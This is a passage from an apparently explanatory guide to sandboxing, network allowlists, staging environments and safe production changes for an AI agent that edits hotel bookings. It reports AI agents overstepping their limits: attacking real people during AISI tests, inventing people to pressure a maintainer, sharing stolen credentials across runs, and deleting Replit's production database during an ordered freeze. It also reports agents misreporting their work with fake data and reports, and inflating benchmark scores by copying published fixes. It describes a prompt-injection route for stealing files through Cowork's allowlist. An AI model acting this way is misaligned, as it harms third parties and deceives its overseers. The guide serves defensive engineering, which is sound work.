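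Even when an agent stays inside the right folder, it can leave files there that later run outside the sandbox. Code projects contain scripts that start automatically when a developer saves a version, builds the program or opens the folder in an editor. Docker advises users to review these files as they would a contribution from a stranger. Some are in a hidden folder and do not appear in the usual list of changes.

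A project can also arrive with harmful settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at start-up and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Rashidi confirmed two patched flaws of this kind, one of which could leak the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user accepts the folder. This order also matters for the sandbox, because a project can add to the list of writable folders, which Claude Code combines from company, user and project settings.

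### When the sandbox gets in the way

Some sandboxes fail without stopping the agent. According to *Sandboxing*, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands unsandboxed if its sandbox couldn't start. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a feature that bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds a security profile, so a routine installation could end up unprotected. A company can change a setting to make Claude Code refuse to run commands in that case. The booking company should make its own harness do the same, since nobody is there to read a warning during an overnight task.

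Sandboxes also break some tools. Anthropic lists Docker and Watchman, which monitors files for changes, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and suggests running Docker outside it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask the user for permission to rerun it outside the sandbox. Companies can turn this off, and probably should, because users readily approve requests.

Teams also loosen the rules themselves. *Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026) describes how makandra's development team gave the sandbox access to all of a computer's Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on the same machine communicate, so that Claude could run tests. The team could not open only the sockets it needed. It accepted the risk because Claude would otherwise have failed at the job or run unsandboxed more often. That may well be the better option, but Anthropic warns that some sockets give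 access to powerful system services that can undo the sandbox's protection. A microVM with its own copy of those services, as in Docker Sandboxes, makes this choice unnecessary.

Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to look for signs of attack, but this software treats Cowork's VM as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The booking company would have the same problem with its microVMs. It can partly solve this by having the harness record each tool call and by collecting logs from inside the VM before deleting it, though code that has taken over the VM could falsify the logs inside it.

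### What is on by default

The two best-documented coding agents have opposite sandbox defaults. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation described Claude Code's sandbox as "off by default". A user turns it on with a command or a setting. It covers only shell commands and the processes they start, not Claude's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). On Windows, the sandbox works only if the user installs Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. For wider coverage, Anthropic points users to containers and VMs.

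OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's documentation in June 2026. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, where the user may have to install bubblewrap first. Seven months earlier, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux version based on Landlock and seccomp, so such details go out of date quickly. Windows had no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox there.

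Prasakis also lists built-in sandboxes for Gemini and Grok Build. A team that uses either should check whether the sandbox is on in its own installation, because a product can include a sandbox without turning it on.

Defaults matter because many users never make the choice themselves. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, most of them engineers, and only 26 said they currently ran a sandbox. Among those who didn't, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking, file sharing and having to set up their tools again. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts and fellow students. It may have undercounted sandbox users, because the 26 respondents who used Codex may not have noticed that it had a sandbox.

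## Controlling what the sandbox can contact

The booking agent has to read guests' details to do its job, so file rules can't hide them from it. Only a network limit can keep them inside the company. The network limit also depends on the file limits. Anthropic points out that an agent without file limits could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network, for example by changing a start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code also blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write, because Anthropic found that a command that changed them could give itself more permissions.

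Egress is the traffic that leaves a sandbox. Engineers usually control it with a proxy, which forwards network requests for other programs, and an allowlist, which names the only destinations the proxy may contact.

### A request's route through the proxy

Suppose an instruction hidden in a guest's special request gets the booking agent to run a command that posts the day's bookings to an outside web address. With a full set of checks, the request would go through five steps:

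1. The command looks for a way out and finds only the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code gives the command a private network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of an AI model, uses an ordered list of rules that can match the host, the path after it and the HTTP method, meaning the type of request (GET fetches a page, POST sends data). The proxy refuses anything the rules don't allow. The stolen bookings would stop here, because nobody at the company put the attacker's address on the list.
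3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numeric address. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that leads only to the machine itself or to the special address where cloud servers can collect their access keys. *Tracekit Box* then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker can't point the name somewhere else in between.
4. If the company has set up inspection, the proxy decrypts the request and checks its path, method and contents.
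5. The proxy forwards or refuses the request and logs the decision. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* returns an error with the reason, so the tool fails at once instead of hanging.

Logs help only if somebody sees them. Docker's *Policies* describes a command that lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted and any blocked requests. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a warning that appears on the agent's proposed code change, where a reviewer is likely to notice it.

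The first step matters most, because the other four have no effect if the agent can bypass the proxy. Ordinary tools find the proxy through settings inside the sandbox, which the agent can remove. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, therefore calls these settings "connectivity, not containment" and enforces its limits in the network itself. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a simple rule on system calls that lets a program connect only to the proxy or to its own machine.

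Inspecting traffic takes the most work. Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, and *AgentBouncer* notes that installing a package and sending data to an attacker look the same from outside unless the traffic is decrypted. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default and trusts the hostname the command gives. Anthropic warns that code might exploit this through domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host in the unencrypted part of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request.

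To decrypt traffic, a company needs its own certificate authority (an issuer that vouches for websites' identities), and every program in the sandbox has to trust it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to install the authority separately for the operating system and for individual programming languages, and then configure the common package managers to use it. *Tracekit Box* creates a new authority for each sandbox and restricts it to the hosts whose traffic needs inspecting, which limits what a thief could do with it.

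Some programs can't use such a proxy. According to Anthropic, most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running the script outside the sandbox, with the user's full access, and having the user approve each run. That may suit a developer at a keyboard, but it would undo the isolation around the booking agent, which needs the database in every task. The company therefore has to add a network rule that allows the agent that one direct connection.

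### Allowing an address allows everything it offers

Claude Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, because the product can't work without Anthropic's API. The security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal files through that entry, as Willison (2026) reported on 14 January. The attack starts with a malicious file in the folder the user shares with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uploads them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account without any part of the sandbox failing.

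Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since the entry permits every function that anyone can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing its API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

The repair adds a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put it inside the VM because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request to its servers.

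Code that took over the whole VM could presumably get around a check that runs inside it. A company that runs its own sandboxes can often run the check outside the VM. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* labels each connection with the identity of its sandbox before passing it to a shared egress service, so the service can apply different rules to different sandboxes.

Package services need the same scrutiny. *Tracekit Box* warns that Go's public package proxy fetches code on the caller's behalf and can relay data out of the sandbox. Go packages are usually named after the web address they come from, so a request for a made-up package could carry stolen text to an attacker's server. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident got past network controls through flaws in a package mirror they had permission to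 use.

For each proposed entry, an engineer should therefore ask what a stranger with an account at that address could receive there. If there is no limit, the entry needs a narrower rule. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code has one for GitHub, where anyone can open an account. Its proxy adds the real GitHub token only after checking the session's own credential and confirming that the agent is sending code only to the configured branch.

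### Five levels of access

| Access | Work it allows | Upkeep | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Tasks whose tools and data are already in the sandbox | Rebuilding the image when a tool changes | Harmful results that someone later uses outside |
| Cached packages only | Also installing libraries | Running the cache and adding what it lacks | Malicious packages, or flaws in the cache |
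| Short allowlist | Also using a few chosen services | Finding, reviewing and removing addresses | Every function at each address |
| Read-only web | Research and reading documentation | Filtering requests, or maintaining a stored copy of the web | Data hidden in web addresses, and injected instructions |
| Open internet | Almost anything | No list to maintain, but constant monitoring | Harm to the company or to strangers |

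An agent often needs the internet only for set-up, so it can run offline afterwards. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in the cloud version of Codex. Set-up scripts first install what the task needs, with network access and any secrets they require. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, offline by default. *Avalon-M1* also changes the network policy between phases, and waits until the new policy is in force before running the agent's first command. Otherwise, the agent might start with the wider access allowed during set-up.

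A package cache suits agents that need new libraries during a task. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable libraries, provides Java packages through a cache that fetches each package on first request. Its developers blocked GitHub to stop agents from finding the published fixes, so they had to install one build tool in advance. They exempted two projects that needed GitHub for set-up. A company should expect occasional exceptions like these, and somebody has to review each one.

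Even a short allowlist takes time to write. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and it offers a ready-made list for common programming work. That list is convenient but broad, with about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com. *Avalon-M1*'s audit mode is a better starting point because it logs what a policy would have refused without blocking anything, so engineers can base the list on what tasks use.

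Tight limits can also make an agent worse at its job. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with an allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points compared with unrestricted runs, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible, but most of the other losses came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. The researchers applied all the limits together, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the network limits. They also didn't tell the agents about the limits, so a company that lists the allowed services in its agents' instructions may see a smaller drop in performance.

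Read-only web access usually means that the proxy permits GET requests and blocks those designed to send data, such as POST. This stops ordinary uploads, but a GET request can leak data too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into opening an address with private information written into it, and then read it in the website's logs. A list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets its agents open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web.

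An agent can also search a stored copy of the web, so it never contacts the sites. Codex does this by default. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter setting for ChatGPT users with sensitive data. It limits browsing to stored pages and turns off several features, including deep research and agent mode. With stored pages, results may be missing or out of date. The pages can also still contain injected instructions, which might lead to a wrong answer even if they can't make the agent send anything out.

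Open network access takes the least work to set up and is the hardest to defend for an agent that works alone. Even without an attacker, the agent may use it in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. *Arctic-SWE* recounts an audit by Cursor in which one model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the company blocked its access to the web and the project's history. The model had been copying many of the published fixes.

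### The AI Security Institute's open-internet test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including how well they can attack computer systems. In July 2026 it ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

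In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

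No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, and the agents did everything through a connection that AISI had opened for them.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped all related runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so some went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding it.

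The test is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do such things. These agents were given an attacking task, had no cyber filters, and had not been told to leave real people alone. Faulty instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, though in other runs agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing and thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI opened the connection mainly for downloading tools, and a package cache or a short allowlist could have met at least part of that need.

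AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time. OpenAI is reviewing how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access. Irregular is a company that tests models for AI developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that some models took offensive action in the real world after the company unintentionally left internet access available.

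### The booking agent's network policy

The booking agent needs only the database. Its client program is already in the image, and the harness contacts the model from outside the VM, so the VM doesn't need an entry for the model's API like the one that let files out of Cowork. The company can write the whole policy in four rules:

| Traffic | Rule |
|---|---|
| From the VM to the bookings database | Allow one address and one port |
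| From the VM to anywhere else, inside or outside the company | Refuse, log with the task number and stop the task |
| From the harness to outside services | Allow only the model provider's API |
| From the machine that builds the image | Allow the package cache, with no guest data or production credentials on the machine |

The second rule also applies to name lookups. An agent could otherwise leak data by looking up a name such as "jane-smith-room-12" under a domain the attacker owns, because the lookup can reach the attacker's server even if the agent never connects to it. The company can write the database's fixed address into the image, so the VM never needs to look up a name. For outside services, whose addresses change, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends rules based on hostnames.

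The third rule covers tools that run in the harness. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict Claude Code's web-fetching tool, for example. The booking company should leave such tools out of its harness. If the agent later has to check room availability with a hotel chain, an engineer can add a tool that makes only that request instead of opening the chain's whole website to the VM. Guests' details still reach the model provider because the model has to read the bookings, so the company has to cover that in its contract with the provider.

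Before enforcing the policy, the company should run it in audit mode for a week, or 1,400 tasks. Some programs in the image will probably try to check for updates, and engineers can turn those checks off. After that, a refused connection should be rare enough to justify stopping the task automatically. A daily review of the log would be too slow for tasks that last 20 minutes.

The company also has to check what the server at the one allowed address can do. Some databases can run programs, write files or open connections to other servers, so an agent might use the database to send out data that its own VM can't. An administrator should disable those functions for the agent's account and restrict the database server's outbound traffic.

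An attacker can still get data out through the table that the agent is supposed to change. If guests can see their booking notes on the website, an attacker could write a special request that makes the agent copy other guests' details into the attacker's own booking, then log in and read them. Every connection in that attack is on the allowlist. To stop it, the company has to limit which columns the agent can change, or check each change before it reaches production.

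## Building a staging environment that predicts production

The company needs a staging environment to check the agent's changes before they reach real bookings. The agent can rehearse a single correction there, and the company can run the agent through hundreds of tasks to estimate how often it goes wrong. Mistakes in staging must not reach production, but staging must resemble production closely enough to predict how the agent will behave there, and these two requirements sometimes conflict.

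### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was making an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, ordering the agent to change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

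Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had run commands without permission and panicked when its queries returned no data. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is weak evidence of why it acted. The damage was possible because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one, so the agent still had a working connection and the right to delete. That connection led to live data because the preview and the published app shared a single database, although Lemkin had assumed they were separate.

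The agent then said that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack, which was more sceptical of Lemkin's account, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, which may explain its wrong answer.

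Most of these details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

### How Replit separated development from production

Masad's post, which NDTV dates to 20 July 2025, also announced that Replit had begun separating the two databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the test version, which gave apps a development database by default so that developers could try structural changes without risking live data.

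Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current design. The agent can create and change tables in the development database. It can read production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date, but it can't modify the production database. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags any structural changes that could remove data, asks for approval, and then applies the changes to production. Users can also edit production data by hand if they turn on a setting.

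Under this design, Lemkin's agent would have deleted only development data. Publishing can still carry an agent's mistake into production. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data. The replica also shows the agent real customers' details, so those details could still leak.

Some older apps took much longer to separate. Under the previous system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion.

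### Cutting staging off from production

The booking company can build the separation in from the start:

1. Create a separate cloud account for staging, with its own network and no route to the production network.
2. Issue separate credentials that production doesn't recognise. Copying the production password into a file named "staging" achieves nothing.
3. Put the environment's name into the name of every server, database and storage disk, and never use the same identifier in both. Names can easily mislead. On Replit, a variable called REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT can read "production" in a workspace that uses the development database, because the variable describes Replit's own platform.
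4. Replace outside services with stand-ins. For payments, this can be the provider's test mode or a small program that imitates its replies. For email, it can be a server that stores every message and sends none.
5. Try to break the separation. An engineer connects from staging to the production database, then presents staging credentials to production. Both attempts should fail, and the engineer repeats them whenever the network or the accounts change.

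The booking agent still needs the stand-ins for the payment and mail services, even though it never contacts either service itself, because the company's booking software might issue a refund or email a guest whenever anyone, including the agent, changes a booking.

A stand-in that always succeeds makes staging too easy. Real payment services decline cards and time out. Sometimes they complete a refund but the confirmation gets lost, so software that retries the refund may pay the guest twice. The stand-ins should produce such faults about as often as they appear in the production logs, and more often in some runs.

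The fifth step is needed because people can be wrong about a separation they believe they have built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic identified only after finding more transcripts in August. Trying to open an outside web page before the tests began would probably have exposed the fault.

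### Choosing the test data

The company can get bookings for staging in three ways. Synthetic data is invented, usually by a program that follows rules about what a booking looks like. A masked copy is production data in which a program has replaced names, addresses and other identifying details. A database branch is a writable copy of the database as it stood at one moment, and changes to the branch don't affect the original.

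| Test data | Realism | Privacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Only the faults that somebody thought to include | Contains no real guests | Engineers' time to write and extend the rules |
| Masked copy | Real faults in real proportions, with altered text | Some guests may still be recognisable | Storage, and updating the masking when tables change |
| Branch of production | Exact at the moment of copying | Contains every guest's real details | Protecting it as carefully as production |

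Branches are quick to create and take up little extra space because they don't duplicate the data at the start. Neon, a database company that Replit has used, describes creating one instantly by pointing to an earlier moment in the database's history. fn2, another vendor, explains that with this technique, called copy-on-write, the copy shares the original's stored blocks and takes up new space only where the two differ. If engineers take the snapshot while the database is running, each copy has to reapply recent changes from a log before it accepts a connection, which fn2 says can increase start-up time from 300 milliseconds to 30 seconds. For 200 rehearsals a day, that would increase the total wait from one minute to 100 minutes.

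The masking program has to give a guest who appears in both the bookings and the payments table the same false name in each, or the fault that the agent is supposed to correct may disappear. Free text is harder to mask, because a special request can mention a child's name or an illness. Even with false names, someone who knows which hotel a friend stayed at, and when, might find the friend's booking.

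The booking company can combine the three. It masks a copy of the database each night, removes the free text and shuts the copy down cleanly. Each test run gets its own branch of that copy. Engineers add synthetic special requests, including some with hidden instructions, because an ordinary day's bookings may contain no attacks. Tests on this data won't reveal a fault that depends on the original text, but the company avoids exposing guests' details each time it runs a test.

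### What a clean set of runs proves

An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1%. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a 1% rate and 300 runs. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When no runs fail, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

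| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Average failures at that rate, with 200 tasks a day | Agent time at 20 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days | 10,000 hours |

So an agent with 300 clean runs could still damage two bookings a day. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, as many tasks as the agent does in 150 days of live work. With 100 runs at a time, the testing would take just over four days, but the company would still pay the model provider for all 10,000 hours. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

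The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, in which agents under test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, describes how that assumption can fail. Separate test runs shared one package service and one credential for it. Agents used the service to leave each other requests, tools and stolen credentials, so a discovery in one run changed what happened in others. Giving each run a fresh sandbox and a fresh branch would prevent most of this, provided the runs share no service they can write to. Running the same booking 300 times also can't replace running 300 different bookings.

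The runs also have to represent the real work, including tasks that the agent can't complete. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The booking company should therefore include some bookings that the agent can't correct, such as one with no payment record, where it should stop and report the problem. Even a representative sample is of little use for predicting how the agent will respond to attackers, who choose their text to make it fail.

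The company has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and a program should check for it by comparing the database before and after each run. The agent's own report isn't enough. NDTV reports that Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The program should also count forbidden attempts that didn't succeed. A run isn't clean if the agent tries to email a list of guests, even if no message goes out because the mail stand-in is down.

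### When tested behaviour doesn't carry over

A bound from staging applies to production only if the agent behaves the same way in both. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why its July tests led to attacks on real people. The full results are in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

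The researchers went back to the point where Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. In long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary to keep it within the model's limits. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while a separate tool simulated the results of its commands so that nothing it did reached the internet.

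Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, when asked directly, it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. When the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction evidently had a large effect where the facts alone had none, but a 12% attack rate is far too high for a control meant to prevent attacks. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. For three of these five, the gap between their answers and their actions mostly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. A company therefore can't find out what its agent will do by asking it, and telling the agent that a database is live won't reliably protect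 the database.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, did so in none of its 300 runs. Those runs were three repeats of 100 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent, and the result is weaker evidence than the clean result in the table above. A larger problem was that the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model stays within its limits. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they had recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and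 Anthropic disagree on this.

Staging can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal use.

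We can infer little from these experiments, or from the original incident, about how often an agent that corrects bookings would misbehave. But the difficulty of testing a model that recognises tests applies more generally, so the company has a reason to use a real database in staging instead of having a language model make up the replies, and to avoid guests called "Test User 1".

It also conflicts with the third step above, because an agent that sees a database called "staging-bookings" can tell that it is in a test. The company can keep the full names for engineers and logs, and show the agent the same short name, "bookings", in both environments. Replit does something similar with its DATABASE_URL variable, which has the same name everywhere but a different value in each environment. Hiding the difference is safe only if the network and the credentials keep the agent out of production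 during a test.

### The same harness in both environments

After its July incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it uses for research models with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request). In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could cut the rate of such attacks more than 100-fold. The report identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another, so it is unclear which one OpenAI tested. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research environment. But even a much smaller effect would make a test with the wrong harness misleading.

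The booking company should therefore test with its production harness. If its engineers test the same model with a short prompt, they might reject an agent that would have been acceptable in production. The more dangerous error is to test with a careful prompt and then go live with a shorter one. To avoid both errors, the company can store the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions and time limits as one package and install it in both staging and production. The agent's token should also have the same scope in staging as in production, or a command that works in staging may fail on the live database.

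Any change to the package weakens the earlier evidence, because those runs tested a different agent. Few companies could afford 30,000 runs every time somebody edits a prompt. A reasonable compromise is to do 300 runs after each change, which will probably catch any failure that occurs in more than 1 in 100 runs. The sandbox and the token's scope then have to limit the damage from rarer failures.

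### How much realism to pay for

Staging and production drift apart unless somebody keeps them aligned. When Replit moved its development databases to its own servers, they stopped using encrypted connections, but its production databases still required them. Apps that always required encryption then failed in development. Replit's suggested fix is to encrypt the connection only in production, so ordinary development work never tests the encrypted connection.

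Permissions can also drift between staging and production. Replit's publishing step copies tables and columns but not triggers (commands that a database runs automatically when data changes) or grants (which set what each account may do). With such a system, engineers could restrict the agent to one table in staging, see every test pass, and go live with an account that can still change everything. The booking company depends on this kind of grant. According to OpenAI's report, security gaps in production often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so checking the two environments once isn't enough.

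The easiest defence is to build staging and production from the same configuration files and have a program compare them every night. It should check table structures, triggers, grants, software versions and the harness package. If any of these differ without an approved reason, the company should stop treating test results as evidence until someone has resolved the difference.

A complete duplicate of production could nearly double the hosting bill, and much of that expense would be unnecessary. The booking agent usually changes one row at a time, so staging can run on a smaller server, without the spare machines that keep production online during a fault. The company needs production-sized hardware only to test the effects of load, such as whether a large update would stop guests from booking. Staging should still match production's permissions, and its stand-ins should reproduce the faults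 of the systems they replace, because both affect what the agent does.

The company can also measure how well staging predicts production. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), a conference session with Replit's president, Michele Catasta, starts from the claim that most teams can't build tests that predict how a model will perform in production. It then presents how Replit combines offline tests with evaluation in live use. For the booking agent, the company could simply compare how often the database rejects a command, or an employee has to reverse a correction, in staging and in production. If employees reverse 1 correction in 300 in staging but 1 in 50 in production, a week of 1,400 live tasks would lead to about 28 reversals instead of the five or so predicted from staging. The engineers should then look for what those bookings have in common and add more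 like them to the test data.

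## Moving an action from staging to production

After a correction works in staging, the agent still has to make it on the live booking, which may no longer match the staging copy. The company refreshes its staging data each night, so by the afternoon a guest may have changed dates, cancelled or paid. The company therefore needs to preview the change on live data and be able to undo it if the preview doesn't reveal a problem.

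### From dry run to wider use

Take the guest who paid for one room and whose booking shows two. Once the agent has rehearsed the correction, the company's software takes it through six steps:

1. **Dry run.** A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. Here the database applies the correction inside a transaction (a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all), lists the affected rows with their old and new values, and then cancels the transaction.
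2. **Review.** A program compares the list with the task. It expects one row, in which the number of rooms goes from 2 to 1. If the command has lost a condition and would change 48,000 rows, the program rejects it.
3. **Approval, where the rules require it.** This correction needs none, because the company can put the old value back. If it also triggered a refund, a person would decide.
4. **Limited first run.** A single correction can't get any smaller. But if the agent has found the same fault in 400 bookings, it corrects ten of them first.
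5. **Checks.** The program reads the changed rows back, compares them with the reviewed list, and confirms that the rooms booked match the rooms paid for.
6. **Wider use or rollback.** If the checks pass, the agent corrects the remaining bookings. If they fail, the program restores the old values.

The extra queries for one correction should take well under a second of a 20-minute task. Most of the work is in writing the review program, because engineers have to specify what each kind of correction should look like.

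A dry run can have side effects. If saving a booking makes the database call the mail service, cancelling the transaction doesn't recall the email. Engineers should move such calls out of the transaction so that they happen only after a commit. A large dry run also locks the rows it touches, so guests who want to change those bookings have to wait until it finishes.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's software that enforces much of this sequence on the server. By default, the gateway turns a request to change data into a draft. It carries out the request directly only if a policy explicitly allows that.

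### When production changes after the preview

Suppose the dry run happens at 10:00, the guest pays for the unpaid second room at 10:10, and the agent commits the change at 10:20. The correction was right when the program reviewed it, but now it removes a room the guest has paid for. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Rashidi finds the same pattern in the Claude Code flaw that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder.

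The longer an action waits after its preview, the more likely the preview is to be out of date. If a booking changes once a week on average, it has about a 0.01% chance of changing within a minute of the preview, and about a 7% chance of changing if the request for approval sits overnight for 12 hours.

Zhu and colleagues close the gap with two hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The gateway computes the first hash during the dry run:

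h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x is the input the agent gave it, and I(t, x) is a summary of what would change. C converts all three to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and H computes the hash. Where a policy requires a dry run, the gateway rejects any request whose hash doesn't match the dry run's. This stops an agent from previewing one change and submitting another, which can happen by accident if the model writes out its command again.

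The second hash covers the state of production:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

The value w(t, x) is a small snapshot of the records involved, such as their version numbers. The gateway recomputes w just before it acts. If the result differs, the gateway refuses the change, and the agent has to repeat the dry run and get fresh approval. The protocol makes this second check optional, but a company whose approvals can wait for hours shouldn't leave it out.

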